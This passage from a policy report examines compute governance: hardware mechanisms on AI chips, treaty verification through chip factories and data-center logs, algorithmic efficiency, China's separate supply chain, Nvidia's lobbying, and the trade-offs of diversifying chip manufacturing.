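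One proposal attaches a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, to compare with what the owner says the chip was doing, or control which other chips it can connect to. A sealed enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart thought that one version could take less than two years to design and test, and that owners could then add it to existing chips. But the system would give whoever controlled the secure processors great power over other people's computers.

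Limiting the connections between chips would reveal less. Companies would divide their accelerators into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions, because text is small enough to send over slow links, but the groups couldn't easily train a large model together.

Suppose a group of chips may send 1 megabyte per second. If it produces 100,000 words or word fragments per second at 4 bytes each, it needs only 0.4 megabytes per second. But if several groups are training a model with a trillion parameters, each may have to send 2 bytes per parameter after every step, or 2 million megabytes, which would take 23 days. If better methods reduced the data a hundredfold, each step would still take more than five hours, and a training run has many thousands of steps. The limit would remain effective for some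 time, but researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication.

Some Nvidia GPUs already offer "confidential computing", which keeps data hidden from the machine's operator. Two countries could agree on a test and use this feature to run it on one country's model without revealing the model to the other. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough to keep out a government determined to break in.

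### Using the factories to verify a treaty

If the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain size, each would want proof that the other was complying. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers, because a developer could spread a training run over many ordinary-looking sites, but every chip has to come from one of a few factories.

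Both countries would first declare the chips they had. Inspectors would visit the data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Other inspectors would monitor new production, so that each new chip entered the inventory before it reached a customer. For processors, that would mean monitoring only TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC. Inspectors would also want to count the memory that SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron and CXMT make.

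Production monitoring can't find chips hidden before the treaty began, so the first inventory would be the weakest part. Sales records would help, though they would be least reliable for smuggled chips, which may make up 18 to 55 percent of China's computing capacity.

Taiwan would be a diplomatic problem. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims the island, and neither China nor the United States could easily sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as an equal party. As a precedent, though, the International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected Taiwan's nuclear facilities for decades under an arrangement involving the United States, even though Taiwan isn't a member.

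Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check how the owners use them. Scher and Thiergart propose that each data center keep a log of its work and that inspectors verify enough of it to show that the unverified time couldn't have been enough for a forbidden training run.

A data center with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If inspectors verify 95 percent of its work, about 11 million chip-hours remain unexplained, which is too few for a run of 10²⁶ operations, since that needs 70 million. But ten such data centers working together would have 108 million unexplained chip-hours, which would be enough. Inspectors would have to verify almost 97 percent of the work at all ten to rule out such a run. They might check the log by rerunning some of the work in a data center that both countries trusted, but such a data center would be hard to set up.

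### What could start now

| Tool | Who has to cooperate | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Factory reports | TSMC and the memory makers | Companies already have the records |
| Register of large holdings | Data center owners | Needs a law, but no new technology |
| Inspections | Host governments | Could start now with trained inspectors |
| Location checks | Chip designers and data centers | In use, but not proven against a determined state |
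| Limits on connections | Data center owners and inspectors | Needs modest changes to existing equipment |
| Secure processors | Chip designers | Needs development and testing |
| Rerunning work | Rival governments | Needs a data center both sides trust |

Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the mechanisms they surveyed needed years of research. They were still optimistic, because inspectors with enough access can do much of what the missing technology would do. Countries could therefore start before secure chips existed if they agreed to inspections. Otherwise they would have to wait for technology that might not be secure enough.

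### Better algorithms and chips already sold

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4, 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier, yet they would have fallen below the reporting threshold that the US government chose in 2023.

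If the computing needed for a given capability falls to a sixth each year, a model that needs 32,500 H100s for 90 days today would need 5,400 next year and 900 the year after. A government could lower its computing threshold to keep up, but it would soon be regulating universities and ordinary companies.

This is the most serious objection to compute governance, and the replies answer only part of it. Large developers also need chips for experiments and to serve their customers, and Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Rules based on a company's total holdings should therefore last longer than rules based on the size of a single training run. Better algorithms also help the companies with the most chips. At a sixfold improvement each year, a developer with 100 times as much hardware as another would reach a given capability about two and a half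 years earlier (6^2.57 ≈ 100). A government that watched the largest developers would have that long to prepare before small ones caught up, but this wouldn't prevent a dangerous capability from spreading eventually.

A rule that covers only new chips would miss those already in use, but their share of total computing capacity would shrink quickly. If capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, they will make up 40 percent of the total one year after the rule begins, 16 percent after two and 6 percent after three. However, they will still work, and better algorithms will let their owners do more with them. The rule can therefore limit who develops the most advanced AI in 2029, but it can't prevent people from using older chips to match today's most advanced AI by then.

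### More designers and a Chinese supply chain

Custom accelerators make some governance tools harder to use. Google, Amazon and OpenAI would each have to build a location check into their own chips and software. Reporting by chip factories would hardly change, because TSMC makes nearly all of these chips. As more companies design their own chips, manufacturing therefore becomes a better place for oversight than design.

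China's separate supply chain is a much bigger gap. In 2026, Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, so its output barely affects a worldwide count. But that output, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, would be enough for 27 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. The United States can limit how many large models Chinese companies train and how many customers they serve, but it can no longer keep them from training a model on that scale. A worldwide limit would need China's consent, including its agreement to allow inspectors at SMIC and CXMT.

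Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls make verification easier by keeping chips in fewer countries. This is true in the short run. But if the controls also speed up China's own chip production, they lead to more factories that only China can open to inspectors.

### Suppliers with a reason to resist

A company that earns most of an industry's profits can spend a lot to protect them. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied successfully, with White House support, to remove an earlier export control measure from the defense bill. In December 2026 Senator Jim Banks said the company had spent $5 million opposing his bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Nvidia now earns that much operating income in less than ten minutes. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a company the means and the motive to gain political power,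 which it can use to protect its market power.

Concentration also makes a company a conspicuous target. Nvidia announced its tracking requirement three days before Jensen Huang had to testify to the Senate about smuggling, and Congress moved the three bills forward soon after the hearing. A hundred small chip companies might have had less influence, but they would have been harder for Congress to question. Nvidia's resistance seems able to soften rules and delay them for a year or two, but it has not been strong enough to stop them once both parties were angry.

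### Can production spread without losing oversight?

A single manufacturer is easy to monitor, but an earthquake or a blockade could stop its factories. That manufacturer, and any government with authority over it, also has a great deal of power over who can build advanced AI. Making the industry less concentrated would reduce these dangers but might make oversight harder, depending on who the new producers are.

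| Change | If Taiwan's factories stopped | Effect on oversight | Power of TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC builds more factories and packaging plants abroad | More production would continue | Almost none | Unchanged |
| Samsung and Intel win more AI customers | More production would continue | Two more companies to monitor | Falls |
| SMIC and CXMT expand | China's production might continue | Depends on China's consent | Falls |

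There is little conflict in the first two rows. An inspector who can monitor one manufacturer can monitor three, and buyers gain a great deal from having a second and third source. Suppose each manufacturer has a 5 percent chance of a long stoppage in a given year, and the causes are unrelated. The chance of losing all production that year is then 5 percent with one manufacturer and one in 8,000 with three. Even if these figures are wrong, moving from one manufacturer to three clearly helps resilience far more than it hurts counting. Withholding chips would become somewhat harder, but Samsung and Intel are in countries that already cooperate with American controls.

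Oversight could also rely more on ASML, since every leading-edge factory outside China needs its EUV machines. ASML ships fewer than 20 of them a quarter, and they are hard to lose track of because they are large and need regular servicing. A register of these machines would show who could make advanced chips, but not how many of those chips were AI accelerators.

Concentration is also less dangerous at ASML than at TSMC. If TSMC stopped production, deliveries of new chips would end within weeks. If ASML stopped shipping machines, factories could keep using the ones they had as long as engineers could still service them, so the main effect would be to stop chip production from growing. A government that wants both oversight and a secure supply should therefore diversify manufacturing and packaging first, and worry less about having only one maker of lithography machines.

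This would not settle who makes the rules. The United States now has most of the power to make them, through its own companies and its influence over ASML and TSMC. It has used that power to protect national security, but also to collect a 25 percent duty. Other countries have good reason to fear that a system for preventing dangerous AI would also protect American companies from competition. Sastry and colleagues suggest limiting such rules to very large amounts of computing and reviewing them regularly. Those limits would protect small developers, but not a foreign company large enough to compete with American ones.

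Shared control would offer those companies more protection. Several governments could run the register together, and a chip could require approval from more than one of them before anyone restricted its use. But any government with a veto could block a restriction that was badly needed. If five governments each independently had a 95 percent chance of agreeing in an emergency, all five would agree only 77 percent of the time. Requiring approval from any three of the five would make a deadlock very unlikely, and no government could cut off a rival's computers on its own.
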